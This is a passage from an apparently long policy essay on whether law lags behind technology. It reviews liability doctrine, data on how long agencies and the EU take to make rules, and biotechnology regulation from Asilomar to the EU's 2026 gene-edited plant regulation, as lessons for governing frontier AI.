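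Physical accidents are harder, because it may be impossible to trace a self-driving car's error to one human decision. Dickinson lists several options for courts. They could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. They could presume carelessness when the accident is of a kind that normally results from it, and make the company prove otherwise. They could hold the manufacturer liable without any proof of fault. Or they could adopt a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and machines doing the same task.

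Dickinson agrees that legislatures and agencies are slow. He cites Marchant and McGarity, and calls the ossification of rulemaking "catastrophic" in fields like AI. He sees this as a reason to rely on courts, because a judge can apply a broad standard such as reasonableness to facts that did not exist when the standard was set. A statute written for one moment may do harm later. In 1996, for example, Congress extended the hacking law from government and financial systems to almost any machine connected to the internet. As computers spread, employers and prosecutors began to use the law in ordinary workplace disputes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a person who is allowed to see certain data does not break the hacking law by using it for an improper purpose.

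Dickinson is partly right to blame Congress for this, but the courts were also slow. Lower courts disagreed for decades, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 25 years after the 1996 amendment. If another vague phrase governed the use of AI agents on the internet today, a company deploying them could wait a long time to learn what the phrase meant.

In *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2002), David Friedman, who taught law at Santa Clara University, explains why general rules leave so much open. He grants that a broad enough rule never needs updating. "Define parentage in whatever way best serves the interests of the child" would resolve most disputes over reproductive technology, and an instruction to maximise economic efficiency could even replace the whole of the law. But nobody could predict, at reasonable cost, how a judge would apply such a rule. Legal systems therefore use more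 specific rules, which rest on assumptions that a new technology can falsify. Under American law, freezing a person ten minutes before death is murder, while freezing the same person ten minutes after death is storing a corpse. That distinction would look strange if doctors learned to revive frozen people.

Friedman defines "new law" as new rules at the level of detail that courts now use to decide cases. By that definition, new technology sometimes requires new law, and he expected advanced AI to be the hardest case. Legal rules assume that each person has a single, lasting identity. If a program exists in a thousand identical copies, the law has no obvious way to determine which copy owns the property or committed the crime. The law can avoid the question by dealing only with the humans behind the program, just as it would deal with the company in the hospital example. Friedman thought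 this would stop working if programs became the equals of people.

His definition also shows that part of the disagreement is about words. If a court makes AI companies pay for accidents without proof of fault, Dickinson can call it an adaptation of an old doctrine, but the companies will still face a new liability. Bennett Moses gives a small example of a court having to choose between old rules. English courts had held that a contract accepted by telephone forms when and where the acceptance arrives, and they had a different rule for the post. In 1955 a court had to decide which rule applied to telex, a system for sending typed messages over a wire, which was as fast as the telephone but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule, but until then the law was unclear, as most lawyers would have said. Bennett Moses regards the common law as remarkably flexible, but also as slow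 and piecemeal.

### When a lawsuit comes too late

Dickinson writes that legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea". The threat of a lawsuit does have some effect before any harm occurs, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat is weaker when the possible harm is very large.

Money also cannot repair every harm. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* lists irreversible harm among the concerns about editing human genes. If an editing error passes to a patient's descendants, damages will not remove it, and the descendants cannot sue before they are born. The hospital's patients might not sue either, because they may never discover that an agent copied their records, or may each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If the agent had broken in and taken nothing,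 there might be no loss to sue over, though the incident would be a useful warning to everyone else. A duty to report intrusions would bring such incidents to light, but a court deciding a private claim between two parties is unlikely to create that duty.

Dickinson would answer that lawmakers cannot know beforehand which technologies will do this kind of damage, and that rules based on guesses can shut out useful inventions. This argument for waiting is strong where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as with a misprinted slogan, but much weaker for heritable changes to the human genome. Courts are therefore a good default for disputes over defamation or deceptive web design, but a poor defence on their own against rare and very large harms.

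### Who leads and who follows

Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, object to the order of events that the image of a race implies. In the usual account, "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards", as an announcement of lectures at the University of Oxford puts it, so law seems by nature to follow technology. Sheila Jasanoff, one of the field's best-known scholars, holds that law is involved from the start. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she writes that law shapes what people understand by invention, ownership, acceptable risk and ethical responsibility.

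Biotechnology shows what she means. In *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on the gene-editing method CRISPR, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) point out that American law requires scientists to commercialise publicly funded discoveries that have economic potential. Patent law then determines who profits. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has kept legal powers over patents from its grants, but when the essay was written it had never used those powers, even where high prices kept patients from treatment. These legal choices influenced which treatments companies developed and who could afford them. The image of a race leaves them out because they were not responses to technology that already existed.

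The critics' main worry is political. In slides for a 2018 talk, Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University summed up the familiar story as "Science races ahead, society [law, ethics] lags behind." Hurlbut argues in *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back* that the way people talk about technological change affects how they govern it. If science leads and everybody else has to catch up, scientists get to decide the direction. According to *CRISPR Democracy*, scientists first narrow the discussion to the risks they know best, as they did for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference of 1975. They then expect the public to defer to them, and treat people who raise other questions, such as those about fairness or ownership, as ignorant of the science.

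The image of a race also makes a country that refuses a technology look backward, whatever its reasons. In 2011 Germany's national Ethics Council reported on the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to prohibit it, and the other thirteen would allow it only under tight restrictions. Parliament followed the thirteen. Jasanoff and her co-authors see this as a free society deciding what it wants, whereas someone measuring how long Germany took to permit the procedure would record a lag.

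The same worry applies to the word "obsolete". Before calling a rule obsolete, one has to know why people supported it, and they may have had several reasons. One of Hurlbut's slides quotes a speaker who said people drew the old line against altering human embryos mostly because nobody knew how to do it. On that view, the rule lapses once the technique exists. But some people opposed altering embryos because they thought it was wrong, and the new technique makes that reason neither stronger nor weaker.

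This criticism seriously weakens Marchant's claim that nobody can realistically slow technology down, but it is less effective against the simpler claim that rules sometimes arrive late. Law can shape a technology for decades and still have no rule for a particular new risk. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* makes this point about its own field, where a country may ban one class of interventions and then have no coherent way to classify the next. Jasanoff and colleagues themselves report that the European right to ask search engines to remove outdated links about oneself emerged only after 20 years of growing internet traffic. They attribute the delay to the time people needed to discover what a permanent public memory was like, not to slow legislators. It was still a regulatory lag, though most of it was probably time spent recognizing the problem.

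### Lags for particular rules

All three objections leave room for measuring lag, but only for a specific rule and a specific problem. A California statute of 1872 presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Courts had used blood tests in paternity cases since the 1930s, and the state changed the statute in 1980 to admit them. That lag of 40 to 50 years applies to one rule and one kind of obsolescence, and does not measure how quickly California dealt with cars or computers.

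Each legal problem raised by the hospital intrusion would need its own measure of lag. An appeals court could settle the meaning of "intentionally" in the first case that reached it, without new legislation. A legislature or an agency would have to impose a duty to test agents before release, and that lag would end when the duty began to apply. If the problem is that prosecution has become too expensive, creating a new offence would not end the lag. People may also disagree about whether the law lagged at all. The hospital might date the lag from the first break-in, while the company might reply that negligence law had always covered the matter.

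## Statistics on how long laws take

Statistics on many rules can test whether lawmaking has become slower, which the lag between one problem and one rule cannot show. Most of these statistics measure the time from a government's published proposal to its adoption, leaving out the wait before the proposal and the phase-in after adoption.

### Forty years of rules at the Interior Department

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers every rule that the US Department of the Interior put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990. Yackee and Yackee found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas OSHA and the EPA date only from 1970. The department also regulates very different things, including endangered species, mining, grazing and free speech in national parks. They compared the years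 up to 1975 with those from 1976, by which time courts and presidents had begun to add the extra procedures.

The number of rules rose by more than half, whereas it should have fallen if those procedures had made agencies give up on rulemaking. The share of proposals that became final rules barely moved, from 89% to 88%. Agencies differed widely, though. Output at the Fish and Wildlife Service grew by over 170%, largely because Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36% fewer final rules. The number of rules seems to depend a good deal on how much work Congress gives agencies.

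Rulemaking slowed down. In the earlier period, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90% within a year. In the later period, it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%. Rules under the Endangered Species Act explain part of the slowdown. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of them within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. The other three main agencies also slowed.

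Whether this counts as ossification depends on how long a rule ought to take. Yackee and Yackee took their benchmark from McGarity, who had written that the Federal Trade Commission's rules took one to two years in the 1960s and that an average rule might later take five. Only 17 of the Interior Department's rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into explaining rules at greater length. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a typical 1959 rule, the agency said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", not whether anyone had presented any. In 1986 the Park Service spent nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington.

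The law professor Richard Pierce rejects this measure. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argues that people who know what each agency is supposed to achieve should judge whether ossification is a problem, and that "a veritable army" of them consider it a serious one. He has a point, since a count of days cannot show whether anybody needed the rule sooner. But expert opinion is as hard to check here as it was in Marchant's essay.

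The Interior figures are a poor test of McGarity's narrower claim, that the process fails for high-stakes rules. Such rules are rare, so a few that took a decade would barely change an average over thousands. The data also exclude any controversial rule that officials decided not to propose, as Yackee and Yackee acknowledge.

### Do extra procedures cause the delay?

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) compared federal rules that had to go through extra steps, such as White House review or an analysis of effects on small businesses, with rules that did not. It covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Rules with the extra steps did not take significantly longer, and some may have moved faster, although this advantage shrank or reversed for proposals that had already been pending for a long time. An older study of 150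 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Rules with extra paperwork probably move faster because important rules get both more review and more staff. Government officials have said that rules with a deadline or the backing of management move more quickly, and these may often be the rules that the White House wants to review. The 2010 data also start in 1983, several years after ossification is supposed to have set in, so they don't cover rulemaking before then.

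Court defeats may also delay rules less than the thesis implies. William Jordan examined 61 cases in which the federal appeals court in Washington had sent a rule back to the agency. According to Yackee and Yackee, he found that the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted in all but five cases, usually fairly quickly.

### The years before a proposal

None of these timings include the work done before a proposal. An agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to do its research and analysis before it publishes anything, so one would expect much of the delay to occur then.

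For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO picked 16 significant rules at random from four agencies, all issued between January 2006 and May 2008, and asked when work on each had begun. The rules took just over four years on average from start to finish. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, three years at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the FDA. The fastest rule, on electronic forums for shareholders, took eight months, and the slowest, on the labels that tell doctors how to use a drug, took nearly 14 years.

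GAO found that the 16 rules took an average of about 2.6 years to prepare and 1.6 years to go from proposal to final rule. One EPA rule on hazardous air pollutants took four years and four months to reach the proposal stage and another six months to finish. The measure used for the Interior Department, which starts at the proposal, would count only those last six months.

Sixteen rules are too few to represent the government, and the starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates. GAO chose case studies because the agencies said they kept little systematic data on the time and staff each rule took. A single snapshot also cannot show a trend. The SEC's speed could come from its exemption from White House review or from the different kind of rule it writes, and four rules per agency are too few to separate the two effects. Officials generally told GAO that the paperwork and small-business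 laws of 1980 took more of their resources than anything the White House had added since 2003.

### Workplace safety standards

The best evidence of a slow agency comes from GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which timed all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) to complete a standard after first announcing publicly that it was working on it. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

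| Decade of completion | Standards completed | Average months, start to final rule | Average months, proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

OSHA slowed sharply in the 1990s and then regained some speed, while its output fell by more than half. Part of the slowdown may come from how the times are counted. Congress created OSHA in 1970, so a standard completed in 1981 could not have taken more than about ten years, and a 19-year standard could not appear in the table before the end of the 1980s. That makes the first decade look faster than it would for an older agency. This problem has less effect on the time from proposal to final rule, which also rose by two-thirds and then fell back. The last decade in the table has only ten standards, so a few easy ones could account for the improvement.

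Congress or a court had set timetables for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. The deadlines do not account for the whole difference, because Congress had also excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine. Even so, OSHA could evidently work much faster when it had a deadline.

Of the agencies in these studies, Interior and OSHA show a slowdown. Interior's rules went from taking months to taking a year or two. OSHA's went from nearly six years to nearly ten, before falling to seven and a half. OSHA is probably the closer comparison for binding rules on frontier AI, although an agency with a deadline from Congress might be faster.

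### The European Union's average

EU figures also start with the proposal, but they cover whole statutes. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on the text. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* reports that the two institutions signed 415 laws in the term from July 2019 to July 2024, on average 20 months after they were proposed.

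That average includes laws on Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine that Parliament rushed through under an urgent procedure. Without these it rises to 24 months. Laws agreed at first reading, which were 86% of the total, averaged 17 months, or 20 without the urgent ones. The remaining laws averaged 39 months. Nearly all of those were budget programmes that the Commission had proposed in 2018, before an election interrupted the negotiations.

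The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives 18 months for first-reading laws in the previous term. Without urgent laws, the time rose from about 18 months to 20, a small slowdown that the pandemic may account for. Including urgent laws makes the EU appear slightly faster, but Parliament had hardly used the urgent procedure before 2019.

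The AI Act took almost 38 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its signing in June 2024. It passed at first reading, and the fairest published benchmark is the average for such laws, 20 months, so the Act took nearly twice as long. That average is still somewhat too low a benchmark for a law of this size, because it covers everything from major new regimes to technical updates. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 118 of the 415 laws needed no three-way negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, up from 28 of 401 in the previous term. An average for heavily negotiated laws alone would be higher, and the AI Act would look less unusual by comparison.

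### AI measures in the US Congress

Only scattered figures exist on how long American AI laws take. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They focused mainly on which risks and industries the documents cover, but they also report that several enacted measures took over a year from proposal to enactment, and give three examples in a footnote.

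The longest of the three examples, a section of a flood-forecasting act, took 664 days. It concerns research fellowships and lists AI among the possible topics. An act to train federal purchasing staff in AI took 445 days, and a section of an act against human trafficking took 435. None of them limits what an AI developer may do. Hung and colleagues contrast these durations with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but a fellowship programme does not go out of date when a company releases a new model. Three chosen examples also do not show the average duration, and the many bills in the collection that never passed have no duration to count.

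The figure of 664 days is close to the highest this method can produce. A bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it, which restarts the count. The Air Commerce Act came more than seven years after the first proposal, but this method would count less than six months, because the Congress that passed it first met in December 1925.

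### Emergency laws

Legislatures can move much faster than any of these averages. On 9 March 1933, during a run on the banks, the US Congress received, debated and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it that evening. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, took three days from introduction to signature. Much of its text came from earlier bills, and it took 24 days if counted from the House version of 2 October. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The EU's urgent laws took 1.7 months on average.

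The usual two years therefore come less from writing and voting on a text than from disagreement, competing business and the time legislators allow for scrutiny. The European Parliament concedes that acting quickly sometimes meant less than full democratic scrutiny. Its members were even unhappier about a treaty article that lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without Parliament. The Commission relied on that article 14 times between 2020 and 2023, but for only five proposals between 2010 and 2020.

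Emergency laws save only drafting time. These all followed an event nobody could overlook, and a harm that builds up slowly may never cause such an event. Agencies also have shortcuts but may be unable to use them. OSHA can issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face a grave danger, but it issued none between 1983 and GAO's review in 2012 because it found the evidence required by statute too hard to assemble.

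### Bans on harmful products

If some countries were generally quicker than others to regulate new dangers, their record on older products would help predict how they will handle AI. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) lists the years when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seatbelts.

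They found that a country that was early with one ban was not reliably early with the others, and that richer countries were often no quicker than poorer ones. Comparing countries avoids the common difficulty of choosing when a lag starts. The evidence against asbestos became available to everyone at about the same time, so the ranking of countries is the same whichever start year one picks. The ranking does depend on countries' circumstances, since a ban costs little in a country that neither mines asbestos nor builds with it. The year of a ban also doesn't show whether it was enforced.

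The result fits Bennett Moses's objection to treating "the law" as one runner in a race. It also suggests that predicting a government's speed in one field from its speed in another is risky. The EU's early move on AI, for instance, would not by itself be a reason to expect it to move early on the next technology.

### The laws that are missing from the averages

These averages suffer from survivorship bias, as does any collection of lags. They are too short because they leave out proposals that failed or are still pending.

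An average taken before a legislative term ends can understate how long laws take, because quick laws finish early in the term and many slow ones pass just before the election. Four and a half years into the EU's 2019–2024 term, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024) put the average for first-reading laws at 15 months. By the end of the term it was 17 months, a rise that could happen even if legislators did not slow down in the last half-year.

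The average includes only proposals that have passed, so it leaves out the 43 that the Commission withdrew during the term and any that are still pending. For example, a reform of the rules on social security for people who move between EU countries was proposed in 2016. Negotiators agreed on a text in 2019 and again in 2021, but national governments rejected it both times, and it was still pending in 2024. Governments also blocked a law on the share of women on company boards for ten years, and it entered the average only once it passed.

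OSHA's average of 91 months for the 2000s leaves out standards it had not finished. At the end of 2010, the agency had been working on a silica standard for about 13 years, a beryllium standard for ten, and a standard for walking and working surfaces for seven. If it had finished all three the next day, the average would have been about 98 months. The true figure must be higher, since none of them was finished even in 2012.

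Medical researchers have a better way to handle cases that are unfinished when a study ends. If a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, they record that the patient survived at least that long, and they calculate the survival rate from all the patients. Researchers can treat pending bills the same way. Yackee and Yackee applied this method to the Interior Department's proposed rules but left out withdrawn proposals, because agencies did not reliably record when they had given up on them. The omission matters because about one proposal in eight never became a rule.

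Counting every failed proposal as an endless lag would overstate the lag. Some proposals were bad ideas, and Parliament had asked the Commission to withdraw ten. The timings for American agencies also leave out some of the fastest rules. GAO notes that an agency may skip the proposal in certain circumstances to save time, and the Interior data has no starting date for a rule without a proposal.

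## Biotechnology from recombinant DNA to gene editing

Most of those averages leave out recognition time. Biotechnology is a good field for measuring it because most of the field's breakthroughs have known dates and its laws fall into clear stages. Biotechnology also has the best-known example of rules that came early.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford were preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Their plan grew to include putting the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack as later saying it would be "a real disaster"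 if one of the agents in use turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* experiment. Scientists made the first recombinant molecules in 1972, so Pollack's warning came before the technology worked.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer inserted antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied and used them. Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire that June. Before leaving, the participants spent about half an hour discussing the hazards and voting to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The Academy asked Paul Berg to lead it, and his group reported on 18 July 1974. The group asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal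 viruses to DNA that copies itself. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. The pause was voluntary, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists observed it universally.

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume their research. They quarrelled over most of the details. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the outside consequences they might face, including lawsuits for negligence, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. At noon the next day they approved a provisional statement, with four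 or five hands raised against it, that allowed research to continue with safeguards that depended on the risk. A new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference ended.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), though the National Library of Medicine gives July. The guidelines required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant working with bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape. At the middle level, EK2, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive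 outside the laboratory.

These guidelines were soft law, but the NIH could enforce them by withholding money from anyone who ignored them. Because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, it could control most of the field without waiting for Congress. Members of Congress proposed several bills in the 1970s, but none became law. Many scientists wanted that outcome, and Issues in Science and Technology describes their self-regulation as partly a tactic to avoid legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private".

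It is hard to count the missing statute as a failure. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reported hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Nobody could have known this in 1976, but the NIH had included a procedure for amending its guidelines, and it first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995, most such experiments were unregulated, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

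### Rules for products

The Asilomar conference dealt with accidents inside laboratories. Its participants left aside the deliberate release of altered organisms because they felt unable to assess it reliably, and rules for it came later.

The United States regulated biotechnology products without passing a new statute. The White House set up a working group in the spring of 1984, published a proposal on 31 December and issued the final *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 1986) on 26 June 1986. Under the Framework, the agency that already handled a given type of product would also handle the biotechnology versions. For example, the FDA would review an engineered drug, and the EPA would review a bacterium sold as a pesticide. One stated reason was speed, since existing laws could give "more immediate regulatory protection" than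 new legislation. Dickinson recommends much the same approach for AI.

The policies took effect at once, although the agencies were still asking for comments on their definition of "pathogen", which partly determined which organisms they would review. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that the old laws suited finished products, not scientific research.

The lag is 13 years if counted from Cohen and Boyer's work, but that measure is harsh because useful products took longer to develop than scientists had expected. Berg dates their steady growth from the mid-1980s, so the Framework was roughly on time for most products.

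Several European countries adopted safety measures for laboratories in the mid-1970s, and in 1982 the Council recommended that all member states register recombinant DNA work. Binding European rules took much longer. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide* attributes them largely to the plan for a single market, which differing national rules would have obstructed. The Commission proposed two directives on 4 May 1988, and the Council adopted both on 23 April 1990. One covered the contained use of modified microorganisms. The other, *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990), covered the release of any genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment. Anyone planning a release needed written consent from a national authority, which had 90 days to reply, excluding time spent waiting for more information or consulting the public. Member states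 had until October 1991 to write both directives into national law.

Soon after the contained-use directive took effect, many people in the EU thought that gene technology was overtaking it and that its paperwork bore little relation to the risks. The Commission began a review in 1993 and proposed changes in December 1995, and the Council adopted them in October 1998. Europe took eight and a half years to revise its laboratory rules, compared with two and a half for the NIH.

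### In vitro fertilisation in Britain

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Four years later the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its report of July 1984 proposed a licensing authority for clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which received royal assent on 1 November 1990, enacted both proposals. The new authority took up its full powers in August 1991.

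How this lag divides between recognition and drafting depends heavily on what counts as the first formal proposal. If the Warnock report counts, recognition took Britain six years and drafting a little over six. On a strict reading, the first proposal was the bill the government introduced in November 1989, so recognition took more than 11 years and drafting took one. The strict reading is misleading because the bill's main ideas were already in the report.

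The inquiry gave Parliament a specific compromise to debate, including a 14-day limit that inspectors could check, though a statute was slow to follow. It also made an interim arrangement possible. In 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body along the lines Warnock had suggested. The delay may have helped the report's supporters. Early in 1985 a large majority of the MPs voting backed a private member's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. By 1990 most MPs were willing to allow research under licence.

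The Warnock committee dissolved once it had reported, but the Act created a standing authority that could revise its code of practice and decide on new techniques without going back to Parliament each time.

### Genetic discrimination in the United States

Genetic tests can show that a healthy person is likely to become ill, which gives insurers and employers a reason to reject them. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that people would need protection against such discrimination in employment and in health and life insurance. Members of Congress introduced bills to address it late that year. President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008, and its rules for employers took effect in November 2009.

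Drafting time accounted for about twelve and a half years, nearly all of the measurable lag. The technology is unlikely to explain the delay, because the basic rule lawmakers were considering barely changed. The Senate passed versions of the bill in 2003 and 2005 with no votes against, but the House did not vote on them, and business groups opposed the employment provisions. Counting only from the introduction of the successful bill in January 2007 would give 16 months.

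Some protection came much sooner, when a broader health insurance law of 1996 stopped group health plans from using genetic information to refuse members. Life insurance was also on Berg and Singer's list, but the 2008 Act does not cover it, so part of the lag they described continues.

### Gene-edited plants in Europe

Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described the gene-editing method CRISPR in 2012. It lets plant breeders change a chosen stretch of DNA, often without adding genes from another species. Europe already had a law that might cover the resulting plants. The 1990 directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally", but exempted certain techniques with a long safety record. The exemption let breeders keep using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, as they had for decades. The EU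 replaced the directive in 2001 but kept this basic structure.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with the newer mutation techniques fell under the GMO rules, because methods only a few years old could not have a long safety record. Oddly, a plant with one deliberate change then needed authorisation even though a plant with many unknown random changes did not. Berg and Singer had complained in 1995 of a similar mismatch between the treatment of engineered and conventionally bred plants.

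Getting from the ruling to a proposal took five years. The Council waited 16 months before asking for a study, which the Commission delivered in April 2021. An impact assessment and a public consultation took up much of the next two years, and the Commission published its proposal on 5 July 2023. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), and adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026.

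The regulation sorts edited plants into two categories. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024), category 1 plants meet criteria of equivalence to conventional plants. GMO law no longer applies to them once the authorities have verified that equivalence. Category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of the GMO rules. The reform does not cover edited animals or microorganisms.

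As of December 2026, the regulation is in force, but most of it does not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, every edited plant it covers remains legally a GMO. The European Commission still has to adopt the delegated and implementing acts that specify what breeders must submit, and it began collecting evidence for them only on 31 August 2026.

The European Commission explains the reform as a pacing problem, saying that science "outpaced the existing framework". But the law never had a gap. In Bennett Moses's terms, the old rule covered too much, which burdened breeders who could not easily sell their plants rather than exposing people to an unregulated danger. Even calling the rule too broad means taking a side, because people who distrust gene editing could reply that the directive did its job by requiring a risk assessment for a technique without a track record.

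### The salmon that waited

A genetically modified salmon in the United States is a clearer example of regulatory delay. AquaBounty developed an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species, which let it reach market size in about half the usual time. Following the Coordinated Framework's approach, the FDA applied existing law, treating the inserted DNA as a new animal drug. The FDA approved the fish on 19 November 2015, 20 years after AquaBounty opened a file with the agency in 1995. It then had to block imports until 2019 because Congress wanted labelling rules first.

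The usual figure of 20 years overstates how long the FDA delayed a finished product, since the company spent many of those years producing the required studies. FDA staff concluded in September 2010 that the fish was as safe to eat as other Atlantic salmon. The five years from then to the approval better measure the delay, and the import ban added more than three. An old law gave the agency power over the fish from the start, so no rule was missing, but the FDA did not publish guidance on how the drug law applied to engineered animals until 2009.

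### Why some rules came quickly

The table splits each lag into its parts, counted in calendar months. The lags for all three sets of recombinant DNA rules start in June 1973, when Boyer described the cloning work. The British row treats the 1989 bill as the first formal proposal. The row for genetic discrimination has no starting event, because no single experiment made such discrimination possible.

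| Rule | Starting event | Recognition time | Drafting time | Phase-in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Cloning, June 1973 | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 11 months | none | 3 years |
| US Coordinated Framework | Cloning, June 1973 | 11 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months | none | 13 years |
| EU directives on GMOs | Cloning, June 1973 | 14 years 11 months | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 6 months | 18 years 4 months |
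| UK fertilisation Act | First IVF birth, July 1978 | 11 years 4 months | 1 year | 9 months | 13 years 1 month |
| US genetic discrimination Act | none | not measured | about 12 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months | not measured |
| EU regulation on edited plants | CRISPR, 2012 | about 11 years | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 1 month | about 16 years |

Drafting took between one and three years in every case except the American discrimination law, and the NIH drafted no faster than the EU. The NIH guidelines stood out for their short recognition time. A formal request for rules came 13 months after the cloning work became known, compared with more than 11 years for the Framework.

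That request came from the scientists themselves. Berg considers this the main reason for Asilomar's success, because the people raising the alarm had the most to lose from a halt. They were also few enough to know one another, and Berg could draw up the final invitation list himself. The common funder then turned their agreement into rules that laboratories had to follow. It also helped that the dispute was mainly about safety. British IVF also involved few clinics and an important public funder, but Parliament was divided on moral grounds over the status of the embryo, which no containment standard could settle.

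Frontier AI meets the condition of small numbers fairly well, since training the most capable models is so expensive that only a handful of companies do it. Some in the industry have also asked for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models. But when an open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, no leading developer announced one. The biologists of 1974 had stopped their own experiments, and most had only a few months of research to lose. They had some commercial interests, as Stanford applied for a patent on the cloning method that November, but there was no industry yet. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for stem cells or modified crops, partly because of economic self-interest, and that objection applies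 more strongly to companies competing to sell AI.

Frontier AI developers have no common funder. They rely on private investment and sales, so no agency can make safety rules a condition of nearly everyone's funding, as the NIH did. A government could write such rules into its own contracts, but a developer that disliked them could give up the contracts and keep its other customers.

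## The internet and social media

Web companies did not need research grants or permits, so no funder could write rules for them as the NIH had for biologists. Binding rules had to come from a legislature, an agency or a court.

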